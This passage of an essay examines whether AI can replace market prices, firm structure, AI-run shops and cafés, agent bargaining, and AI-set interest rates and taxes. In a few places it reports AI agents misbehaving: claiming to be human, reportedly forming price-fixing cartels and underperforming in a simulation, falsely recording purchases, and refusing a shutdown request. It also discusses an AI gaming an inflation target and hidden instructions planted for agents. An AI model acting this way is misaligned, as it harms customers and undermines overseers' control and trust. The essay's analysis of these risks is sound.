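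Chile's Cybersyn project, under President Salvador Allende in the early 1970s, was less ambitious. According to Fernández Salguero, it combined frequent reports from industry with statistical checks that flagged unusual figures, and left decisions to people. A military coup overthrew Allende in 1973, before anyone could judge whether Cybersyn worked. Because the project was closer to a warning system than a central plan, even its success would have revealed little about whether planning could replace prices.

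### Whether Amazon and Walmart count as evidence

Large companies are a more recent example. *The People's Republic of Walmart*, a book discussed in The Baffler, argues that corporate planning already works and that a democratic society could take it over. Managers at Walmart and Amazon decide what to stock, where to store it and how to move it, and their departments mostly don't buy from each other. Shalizi, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, similarly observes that most people in capitalist countries work in organisations where managers coordinate them by instruction.

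These companies show that computers and managers can coordinate a huge number of products, but not that planners can do without market prices, because the companies constantly use prices from outside. In the two-good example, planners needed to know whether a unit of water was worth more than two thirds of an hour of skilled labour. A company can work this out from its bills. If a unit of water and an hour of skilled labour each cost $30, the water is worth a full hour of labour, so the company chooses the method that saves water.

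Sinclair Davidson relies on the same point when he argues that planning within a firm works only if outside markets supply prices. Profit also gives a firm a simple goal, which a planner for a whole country would lack. If the firm plans badly, its customers can shop elsewhere.

It isn't clear how large a company could grow before it had too few market prices to plan with. A company that ran a tenth of the economy would still buy most things at prices set by others, but if it ran nine tenths, it would mostly supply itself and have few outside trades from which to judge what its machines and materials were worth. Shadow prices, which the company would calculate internally, could fill some of the gap, but only if its divisions reported their costs honestly.

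Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have modelled how AI could make larger companies workable, and governments could use AI to design taxes. Both could happen on a large scale without showing whether AI can replace market prices, because companies and tax authorities would still use those prices.

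## How AI moves decisions between firms and markets

AI could change who makes economic decisions even if market prices remain. The headquarters of a café chain can tell every café what to bake, or independent cafés can decide for themselves and buy bread from whichever bakery makes the best offer. Some economists expect AI to make companies larger and give headquarters more control. Others expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use, which would give companies less reason to do work in-house.

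### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that companies exist, even though people could buy everything from each other in markets, because using a market has its own costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, list these transaction costs as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. A firm avoids many of these costs by employing people and telling them what to do. But managing employees is costly too, so a firm makes something itself only if that is cheaper overall than buying it.

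Suppose a café can bake its own bread for $800 a month, plus $100 of a manager's time. A bakery would charge $780, but finding the bakery, haggling and checking deliveries would take $150 of the manager's time. Baking costs $900 in total and buying costs $930, so the café bakes.

- If AI cuts only the cost of using the market by 90 percent, buying costs $795 and the café buys.
- If AI cuts only the cost of managing the baking by 90 percent, baking costs $810 and the café has even more reason to bake.
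- If AI cuts both by 90 percent, buying costs $795 and baking $810. The café buys, because the bakery is better at making bread.

Whether cheaper transactions will shrink firms therefore depends on how much cheaper management becomes at the same time. Once both are nearly free, it depends on who can produce at the lowest cost.

### The argument for more central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, each running a café, for example. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Everyone then decides how much effort to put into the business, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so people make it only if they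 expect to gain from it when they later divide the proceeds.

The model divides the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which headquarters and the two managers could join the business. The managers can work together only through headquarters. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone. In one order, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two, the manager joins last.

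Suppose that a manager's extra effort adds $60 when the manager and headquarters run one café together, but only $12 when the manager runs it alone. The manager's local autonomy is then 12/60, or 0.2. If the manager owns the café, these cases contribute the following to the manager's reward for the effort:

60 × 1/6 + 12 × 1/2 = $16

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager working alone has no café to run, so the $12 disappears. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies the $60 by a coordination gain. If the gain is 2, the reward is $120 × 1/6, or $20. The two orders in which everyone is present contribute the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so they don't affect the comparison.

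The manager's reward is therefore higher under central ownership if the coordination gain is above 1.6. In general, central ownership is better if:

coordination gain > 1 + 3 × local autonomy

Any gain from coordination is enough when there is no local autonomy, but the gain has to be above 4 when there is full autonomy. Central ownership can be better even below the threshold, because owning the cafés always strengthens headquarters' own reason to invest.

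This result changes if the managers have knowledge that they can't pass on. Suppose each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of local customers. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can't use the second one when it works with only one manager, so there is no coordination gain in that case. The manager's reward is then $10 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership. This restates Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge as a question of who should own what.

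AI restores the original condition if it can record the managers' knowledge in a form headquarters can use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who knows that a customer loves peppermint ice cream. A system that analyses every sale could now detect this preference too, and copy the information to headquarters at almost no cost.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. In a version of their model with many managers, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that headquarters can handle only some of the cafés at once. The table applies their formula to a chain of 100 cafés with local autonomy of 0.2.

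| Cafés that headquarters can handle | Coordination gain needed for central ownership |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

An AI system that lets headquarters handle all 100 cafés instead of 10 would therefore cut the required gain by nine tenths. The formula assumes that coordinating two cafés multiplies the value of effort as much as coordinating 100 does, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

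The model also addresses ownership more directly than daily decisions. A chain could own every café and still let each manager, or a separate AI agent in each café, choose the menu. Whether AI moves decisions as well as ownership to headquarters depends on how owners use it.

### Evidence that control was already moving to headquarters

Computers began to centralise decisions in some companies long before conversational AI existed. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart's central planning used a satellite network that linked its stores to headquarters from 1987.

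Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite industry-wide figures. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mostly in sales rather than staff.

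These trends fit the prediction, but other changes over the same decades, such as cheap imports and new motorways, could also have helped large chains. National concentration can also rise while local choice increases, as when a chain opens a shop in a town that had only one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends don't necessarily predict the effects of more powerful AI.

They also describe several conditions that would keep decisions local:

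- Some situations are so rare that AI has little data about them, and a person on the spot may judge them better.
- Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.
- Nobody can write a contract that covers everything, even between machines, so a local agent may need authority to deal with surprises.
- Competition and privacy rules may keep control local, and the law or customers may insist on a person, as with the doctors and therapists mentioned earlier.

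Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect better AI to make the first condition less common. But the legal limits and the preference for people don't depend on AI being worse at the job. For instance, a country that wanted many independent pharmacies could keep them by law, no matter how well a central system could run them.

### Why the same AI could help small firms

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy. A café franchise usually has a manual for running each café, while the people who understand marketing and supply chains work at headquarters. AI could give an independent café owner much of the headquarters staff's expertise, such as how to forecast demand and decide how much stock to hold.

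In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this would raise local autonomy. If autonomy rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed for central ownership with two managers would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. AI that made managers' knowledge easier to copy could therefore make central ownership workable but also less worthwhile.

Some evidence suggests that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a group. In an experiment Goldfarb cites, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. But teams can also use AI, so the result doesn't show that individuals will catch up with large companies.

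How AI moves decisions between firms and markets depends heavily on who has access to the best AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, especially if several developers compete. By late 2024, 40 percent of US adults under 65 already used generative AI. But a small firm with only last year's model might still lose to a large one that could afford the newest model and much more computing power.

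Both sides use OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person, billion-dollar company as an example. The owner of such a company would control work that once needed hundreds of employees, which is extreme centralisation within the firm. Yet if thousands of people could each start one, control over the whole economy would be less concentrated than it is now. The number of employees per firm is therefore a poor indicator of who controls the economy.

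### What cheaper transactions would do to markets

AI agents could search, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to significantly change what firms make themselves and what they buy from others. They think agents will be adopted first where people already pay someone to act for them, as in house sales and job searches. An agent can hold hundreds of negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because it has no personal time to give up.

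Some decisions are much easier to hand over than others. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things, and might struggle to describe them all. After a short conversation, an AI agent could know enough to sell a house well but not enough to choose a good one for a buyer.

Better knowledge of people's wants would also make some new kinds of market practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching people, which can be applied to jobs:

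1. Each worker applies to the employer they like best.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and employers may drop someone they had kept in favour of a better applicant.
4. This continues until no rejected worker has anyone left to apply to.

At the end, no worker and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got. Workers also can't gain by lying about which jobs they prefer. But everyone has to rank a large number of options, which few people would do by hand. An AI agent could draw up the ranking from a conversation. A central program would then match separate buyers and sellers, much like in the electricity markets described earlier.

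If everyone uses agents, though, markets could work less well. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to 5 of 100 employers. The average employer gets 50 applications and spends about four hours reading them, at five minutes each. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies to all 100 employers, each employer gets 1,000 applications and spends about 83 hours reading them. The number of jobs and workers stays the same, and an application no longer shows that someone particularly wants the job.

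Employers could use AI to read the applications, but that wouldn't show them which applicants were keen, as applications once did. A small fee for each application might, although a fee that barely matters to a rich applicant could deter a poor one. Shahidi and colleagues suggest similar charges for social media posts and for agents that visit websites.

Firms can also make their prices harder to compare. A hotel might advertise a room for $100 and add a $30 fee on the last page of the booking. An AI agent could find the fee more easily than a traveller, so hotels would have a reason to invent more complicated charges. Many economists expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. This is a good reason to doubt that AI agents will make markets close to perfect.

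Who owns the agents also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a platform, such as an online shop, lends to its customers. The platform's agent may know the shop better, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the platform the most. One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in this question. If one platform's agents acted for most buyers and sellers, that company could end up making many of the decisions, even in a market of many small firms.

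### AI agents as shop managers

No one has tested either prediction on a whole industry, but several companies have let AI run a small business. These trials show how well AI can do the management that both predictions rely on.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a person. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run the shop.

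Anthropic then gave the shop newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and check prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December 2025. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

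Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to make it more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. On some nights the two agents also had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. Companies often rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes, but a second copy of the same AI is a weaker check because it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Under central control, a headquarters that used one model to supervise thousands of copies of itself could repeat an error everywhere.

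The agents also missed legal problems. An engineer offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price had risen to $1, the shop would have owed $140. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

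Outside Anthropic, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending machine agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A store and a café run by AI in 2026

Andon Labs moved to larger businesses in 2026. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired staff in the first weeks, but made mistakes with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. In September, a Slashdot headline described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

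Luna, an AI store manager, recommended firing a worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Headlines in August announced that Luna had fired the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of a policy it had written itself, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

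An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, started running a café in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor tables. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported in May that the café had sold $5,700 of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

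An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model could consider at once. Once old orders fell past that limit, the agent could no longer take them into account. The problem seems fixable, since a simple list of past orders would help and newer models can keep track of longer tasks.

But Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. This is partly because the café is so small. If an AI manager costs $50 a day, it costs $5 per sale at 10 sales a day but only 10 cents per sale at 500.

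These losses are hard to interpret because Andon Labs didn't open a similar café with a human manager. New cafés often lose money, and people may not have wanted what this one sold. The specific mistakes are better evidence of how well the AI managed, because a competent manager would have noticed problems like the 3,000 gloves.

Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is much more optimistic. In June he told Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*) that AI could already replace people in a vending machine company, and might do so at a company like Walmart in about two years. He conceded that the agents do best when the business is simple. Petersson has a commercial interest in this forecast, and the café's later results give it little support.

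A test by about 25 Fortune journalists showed one reason for this. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed an agent buying supplies for a conference. It lost track of orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Walmart's managers handle far more requests than that, so this failure matters for central control. A company could split the work among many agents, but it would then face the problem of coordinating them again.

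### Agents that bargain with each other

AI agents can expand markets only if they can trade for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than 10 minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got $100 to spend. Their AI agents then wrote advertisements, haggled and agreed on deals without asking anyone for approval.

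Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets went ahead. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants rated the deals as fair on average.

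Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of that on each deal. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

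Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people with the weaker model couldn't easily make up for it with better instructions.

Most people also didn't notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If they had answered at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

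This weakens a common defence of markets, that people will switch if they get a bad deal, because people won't switch away from an agent they don't know is bad. Independent tests of agents might help, as they do for cars. The gap would matter less in a supermarket, where the seller sets one price for everyone, than in a market for used bicycles.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can agree on ordinary trades, but weaker evidence that they make markets more efficient. Anthropic didn't run a version in which the employees bargained for themselves. Many of them might not have bothered to haggle over a $12 item, so the agents may have created trades that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But the participants were volunteers with free money to spend, and one of them ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. Still, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

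### When agents fix prices

Agents that set prices might learn not to compete. Take two shops that buy a drink for $2 and can sell it for $3 or $4:

| Prices | Profit of the first shop | Profit of the second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $3 and sell 50 | $50 | $50 |
| Both charge $4 and sell 40 | $80 | $80 |
| The first charges $3 and sells 90, the second charges $4 and sells 5 | $90 | $10 |

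If both charge $4, either shop can earn an extra $10 a day by cutting its price. But once the other shop matches the cut, both earn $50 a day, which is $30 less than before. Two shops that expect this response may keep prices high without ever discussing it. AI agents could make this easier because they can check a rival's prices every minute and respond at once, so a price cut would hardly be profitable even for an hour.

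Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, and that the model underperformed. This is weak evidence about what agents would do in a real market, because the account is brief and second-hand, and no competition authority could fine anyone in the simulation. But it suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily compete harder.

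Price fixing also makes it harder to tell firms and markets apart. If the agents of ten independent shops all keep to the same high price, customers are in much the same position as if one company owned them all. They would pay monopoly prices without any savings from central coordination.

### Liability, long horizons and adversaries

In all these tests, a company backed the AI. Andon Labs legally employs the workers at its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, and at Anthropic a person had to approve Claudius's purchases. Nobody has yet had to determine who pays when an AI manager without such backing breaks a contract or injures a customer.

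Shahidi and colleagues describe two main options for assigning liability. Under negligence rules, the person who relied on the AI pays if they were careless. Under strict liability, the company that developed or deployed the AI pays even if it was not careless. The European Union extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but it is much less settled how they would apply to an agent that makes its own deals.

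Liability is also a transaction cost in Coase's sense. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deals a year and gets 99.9 percent of them right, but each failure costs the firm $5,000. The ten failures cost $50,000 a year, or $5 per deal. If the agent saved only $3 of someone's time on each deal, the firm would be better off without it.

The tests were short, too. Project Deal lasted a week, and by November the Stockholm café had been open for about seven months. Managers often make investments that take years to pay off, such as training staff or building a reputation. These investments decide the outcome in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, but none of the experiments measured how well AI makes them.

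Most of those who tried to trick the agents were colleagues or journalists doing it for fun or as a test. Some of the defences held. For example, the agent that Fortune tested rejected a forged letter meant to make a request look official. It also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. That refusal would be right if the request came from a customer with no authority over the agent, but dangerous if it came from the owner, so a business that runs without people needs an agent that can reliably tell them apart.

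Criminals would try harder than journalists to trick agents, and they would have AI of their own. They could also hide instructions for an agent in an ordinary web page or product description. Inside a firm, the firm can control which agents and data its own agents deal with, but in an open market its agents have to deal with strangers. So as long as agents are easy to trick, firms have a reason to keep more work in-house, even if AI has made buying from outsiders cheaper.

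## Taxes, interest rates and budgets set by AI

Governments and central banks could also hand decisions to AI, but citizens can't switch to a competitor if the AI makes mistakes. Making policy involves choosing a goal and setting an instrument to reach it. In Britain, for example, the government sets an inflation target of 2 percent, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. AI could become much better than people at setting instruments without gaining the right to choose the goals.

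### A formula for interest rates

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula, now called the Taylor rule, for a central bank's interest rate:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above its normal level. Suppose that inflation is 4 percent, the target is 2 percent, the neutral real rate is 2 percent and output is 1 percent above normal. The formula then gives:

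2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 percent

Central banks still have committees set interest rates, even though anyone can do this calculation in seconds. One reason is that nobody can observe the neutral real rate or the normal level of output. If normal output is 2 percent higher than economists think, output is about 1 percent below normal and the formula gives 6.5 percent. If the neutral real rate is also 1 percent instead of 2, the formula gives 5.5 percent.

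Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, point out in *AI and the global economy* (2026) that AI is making these inputs harder to estimate because it affects demand and supply at the same time. Better AI might improve the estimates. But economists still disagree years later about what normal output was, so there are no correct answers to train an AI on.

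The formula also leaves out most of what a committee knows, such as whether a large bank is about to fail. Better AI would largely remove this reason for having a committee, since it could take in far more information than any member. Committees also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds, as the European Central Bank (ECB) economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) notes in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*. AI could presumably help with those decisions too.

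Two other reasons would remain however good AI became. One is that the weights of 0.5 are partly value judgements. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 2 percent below normal, the formula gives an interest rate of 6 percent. Someone more worried about unemployment might double the weight on output, which gives 5 percent. Data can show roughly how many more people would lose their jobs at the higher rate, but not whether lower inflation is worth it. The other reason is that when people lose their jobs or homes because of high rates, politicians and voters want someone they can hold responsible for the decision.

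### Simulated rate-setting committees

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Twelve AI agents play its members, each with a profile based on a real member's career and speeches. The agents get the economic data available before the meeting, discuss it and vote on a rate that the chair's agent proposes.

Kazinnik and Sinclair compared the results with 218 real meetings from 2000 to June 2026. The table covers the 74 meetings at which the real committee changed its rate.

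| Method | Average error, percentage points | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.13 | 92% |
| Simple Taylor rule | 0.35 | 66% |
| Assuming no change | 0.37 | 0% |

Across all 218 meetings, the simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 91 percent of the time, but always predicting no change would have been right 66 percent of the time.

The agents run mainly on GPT-4o, an old model that may have memorized many of the real decisions. Two findings suggest that it was not simply repeating them. Its errors were about the same size before and after its training data ended in October 2023, although only about 20 of the meetings came after that date. Its largest errors were also at emergency meetings whose outcomes it could give when asked directly.

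A bigger limitation is that every simulated meeting starts from the economy that real decisions produced, so the agents never face the effects of their own mistakes. Holm-Hadulla noted that an earlier version was much less accurate in a separate, "unconditional" test.

An AI that accurately predicts a committee's decisions might still not set good policy, because it would repeat the committee's mistakes. US inflation was already above 7 percent when the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and a perfect simulation of its rate-setting committee would have waited just as long.

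Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, reported even higher accuracy, with correct predictions for 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. But their agents could see financial markets' odds for each outcome from shortly before the meeting, when traders can usually guess the decision.

In another experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated high inflation and weak growth, and replaced four of the twelve simulated members with "hawks", who favour higher rates to fight inflation. This changed the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points. Replacing real members takes years and often needs the Senate's approval, but replacing simulated ones only requires editing a few paragraphs. If an AI set interest rates, whoever wrote its instructions could therefore have a large influence on them.

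They also tested political pressure. When a president's demand for a particular rate reached only the chair, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision didn't change. When the president made the demand publicly, members' preferred rate moved by about a tenth of what the president asked for.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that a single demand has a small effect. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) uses Reuters news reports from 1988 to 2025 to measure political pressure for lower rates. Each additional instance of pressure went with a fall of about 0.01 percentage points in the rate that traders expected that month, equivalent to a 4 percent higher chance of a cut at the next meeting. The estimate doesn't show whether the committee's decisions changed. Still, a single AI system would lack the safeguard of committee members who can outvote a chair who gives in to political pressure.

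When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the discussion rounds, dissent rose by about 40 percent but the forecasts got no worse. This is weak evidence that real discussions don't improve forecasts, because the simulated members all had the same data and the same underlying model, so discussion could add little new information. Holm-Hadulla points out that real members may get their information from different sources.

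### What central banks and governments use AI for

Central banks mostly use AI to inform decisions. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) describes uses in statistics, economic analysis, payments and bank supervision. One program sorts social media messages about prices by whether they suggest higher or lower inflation, to produce a daily measure of expected inflation.

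Central bank researchers also use language models to study policymakers. In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) applied such models to transcripts of the Bank of England's rate-setting meetings from 2015 to 2017. Members' views on growth and inflation both predicted votes for higher rates, but only their views on growth explained votes for cuts. An AI adviser could use this kind of analysis to show members how consistent they had been.

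NDTV reported on a survey of ten central banks in which more than 60 percent of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. The banks furthest along in adopting AI were the most cautious about its risks.

People still set US interest rates. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise its rate to 3.75–4 percent, according to IANS's *US Fed sets up AI task force to guide policy*. The Fed has also set up a task force to study how AI could affect the economy and future monetary policy.

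The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports, from a survey of 60 economies, that officials elsewhere in government often use AI informally and for individual tasks. Access to AI has spread faster than formal guidance. Some ministers may therefore already be relying on AI analysis without knowing it.

### Taxes designed by AI

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) let an AI planner learn how to tax simulated workers, who were also AI agents. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and some earned more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket. All the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learned by trial and error to earn more for less labour, while the planner learned to improve whichever measure of welfare the researchers chose.

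In a simpler economy with a known best answer, the planner found almost the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the building economy, it did better than the formula:

| Planner's goal | Gain over Saez's formula, 4 workers | Gain over Saez's formula, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing, with more weight on the poor | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

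The choice of goal also affected which ordinary tax system did best. Saez's formula always scored higher than a simplified US income tax on average wellbeing, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity. An AI planner can search for the best taxes only after someone has chosen between these goals.

High earners also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. The planner had set high rates on middle incomes and lower rates on some higher ones. In a simplified version, the first 40 coins are untaxed, the next 120 are taxed at 50 percent and anything above that is taxed at 10 percent. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. If the same worker earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, they pay only 72. The planner outperformed Saez's formula despite such tricks.

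In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let people's votes determine the goal. Groups of four people played an investment game in which one player got 10 coins per round and the others got between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a payout. If the fund pays everyone equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back, so each player has a reason to let the others contribute.

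The researchers trained an AI to design a payout scheme that players would vote for. It practised on neural networks that imitated how earlier players had contributed and voted. New players then tried the AI's scheme and a rival scheme for ten rounds each, and voted on which to use in a final game for money.

| Rival scheme | Vote for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal payouts | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
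| Payouts depend on the share of their coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| People who had trained for about an hour to win votes | 63.3% |
| An AI trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |

The AI's scheme mostly rewarded players according to the share of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less. But it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of them.

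This is good evidence that AI can find a popular policy when the rules are simple and people can try the alternatives, but voters can't try two national tax systems before an election. Koster and colleagues also warn that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities, and they deny that their results support "AI government".

### How people respond to a new policy

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, an AI might learn from past data that cutting interest rates after a stock market crash helps the economy. If it then cuts rates after every crash, investors may take more risks because they expect a rescue, and crashes may become more common.

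Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the problem because the simulated workers adapt to each new tax. This is partly right. When the planner raised taxes on the highest incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so poorer workers earned less. Saez's formula leaves out this kind of indirect effect.

But simulated workers can respond only in ways that the programmers allowed, so they can't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote out the government. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises caution about the planner's advantage over Saez's formula for this reason, and because the advantage depends on the chosen welfare measure. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real-world policy.

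An AI trained on a wrong model of people can produce bad policy. Koster and colleagues trained one on purely self-interested players, and when players started with unequal amounts, it paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

Governments could reduce this risk by trying AI-designed policies on a small scale first. Trials would reveal tax tricks that nobody had thought of, but they could miss effects that appear only when a policy covers the whole country, such as changes in wages and prices.

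### When the AI games its target

An AI system could also meet its target without achieving what people wanted. Suppose a government tells it to keep measured inflation at 2 percent and lets it control subsidies. If petrol makes up 4 percent of household spending, a subsidy that makes petrol 10 percent cheaper lowers measured inflation by 0.4 percentage points that year. But taxpayers pay for the subsidy, and underlying inflation does not change.

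People game targets too, as the Soviet factory managers did. A government can limit the problem by giving an AI few policy instruments and having independent statisticians measure the results. An AI that controlled only the interest rate would have far fewer ways to cheat than one that also controlled taxes and subsidies. This is a reason to give these decisions to separate systems, even if one system could in theory coordinate them better.

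### When many institutions use the same model

Suppose five committee members each have a 70 percent chance of making the right decision. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If they all follow the same AI model, which is also right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

Real committee members don't make fully independent errors either, since they see many of the same forecasts. A shared AI model could still be worth using if it were right 90 percent of the time, but its mistakes could affect many countries at once. According to a headline on Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* page, the BIS found that OpenAI's models are the most popular among central banks. The 2025 BIS report warns that institutions using the same algorithms may react the same way in a crisis, for example by all selling assets at once.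 Central banks could reduce this risk by comparing models from different developers, though models with similar training data may still make the same mistakes.

### Who answers for the decision

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who is accountable for a judgement when AI has shaped the information behind it. The officials who made the decision could be, but only if they can understand and challenge the AI's advice. The 2025 BIS report notes that complex models make it hard to explain, for instance, why inflation is likely to rise. The Taylor rule is less capable, but anyone can check the calculation that gives 7.5 percent.

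Elected governments already let unelected officials set interest rates. Many people accept this because the law sets the goal, the officials explain their decisions in public, and the legislature can change the law. AI could fit into the same arrangement if a named official had to publish the AI's forecasts, its past errors and the reasons for following its advice. But making the official responsible would achieve little if their career suffered only when they rejected the AI's advice.

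### How much to delegate now

| Decision | Degree of delegation that the evidence supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging errors in data or suspicious payments | AI decides what to flag, and people can overrule it | People can check many cases quickly |
| Forecasting inflation and growth | AI advises | Results arrive within months, but a wrong forecast can be costly |
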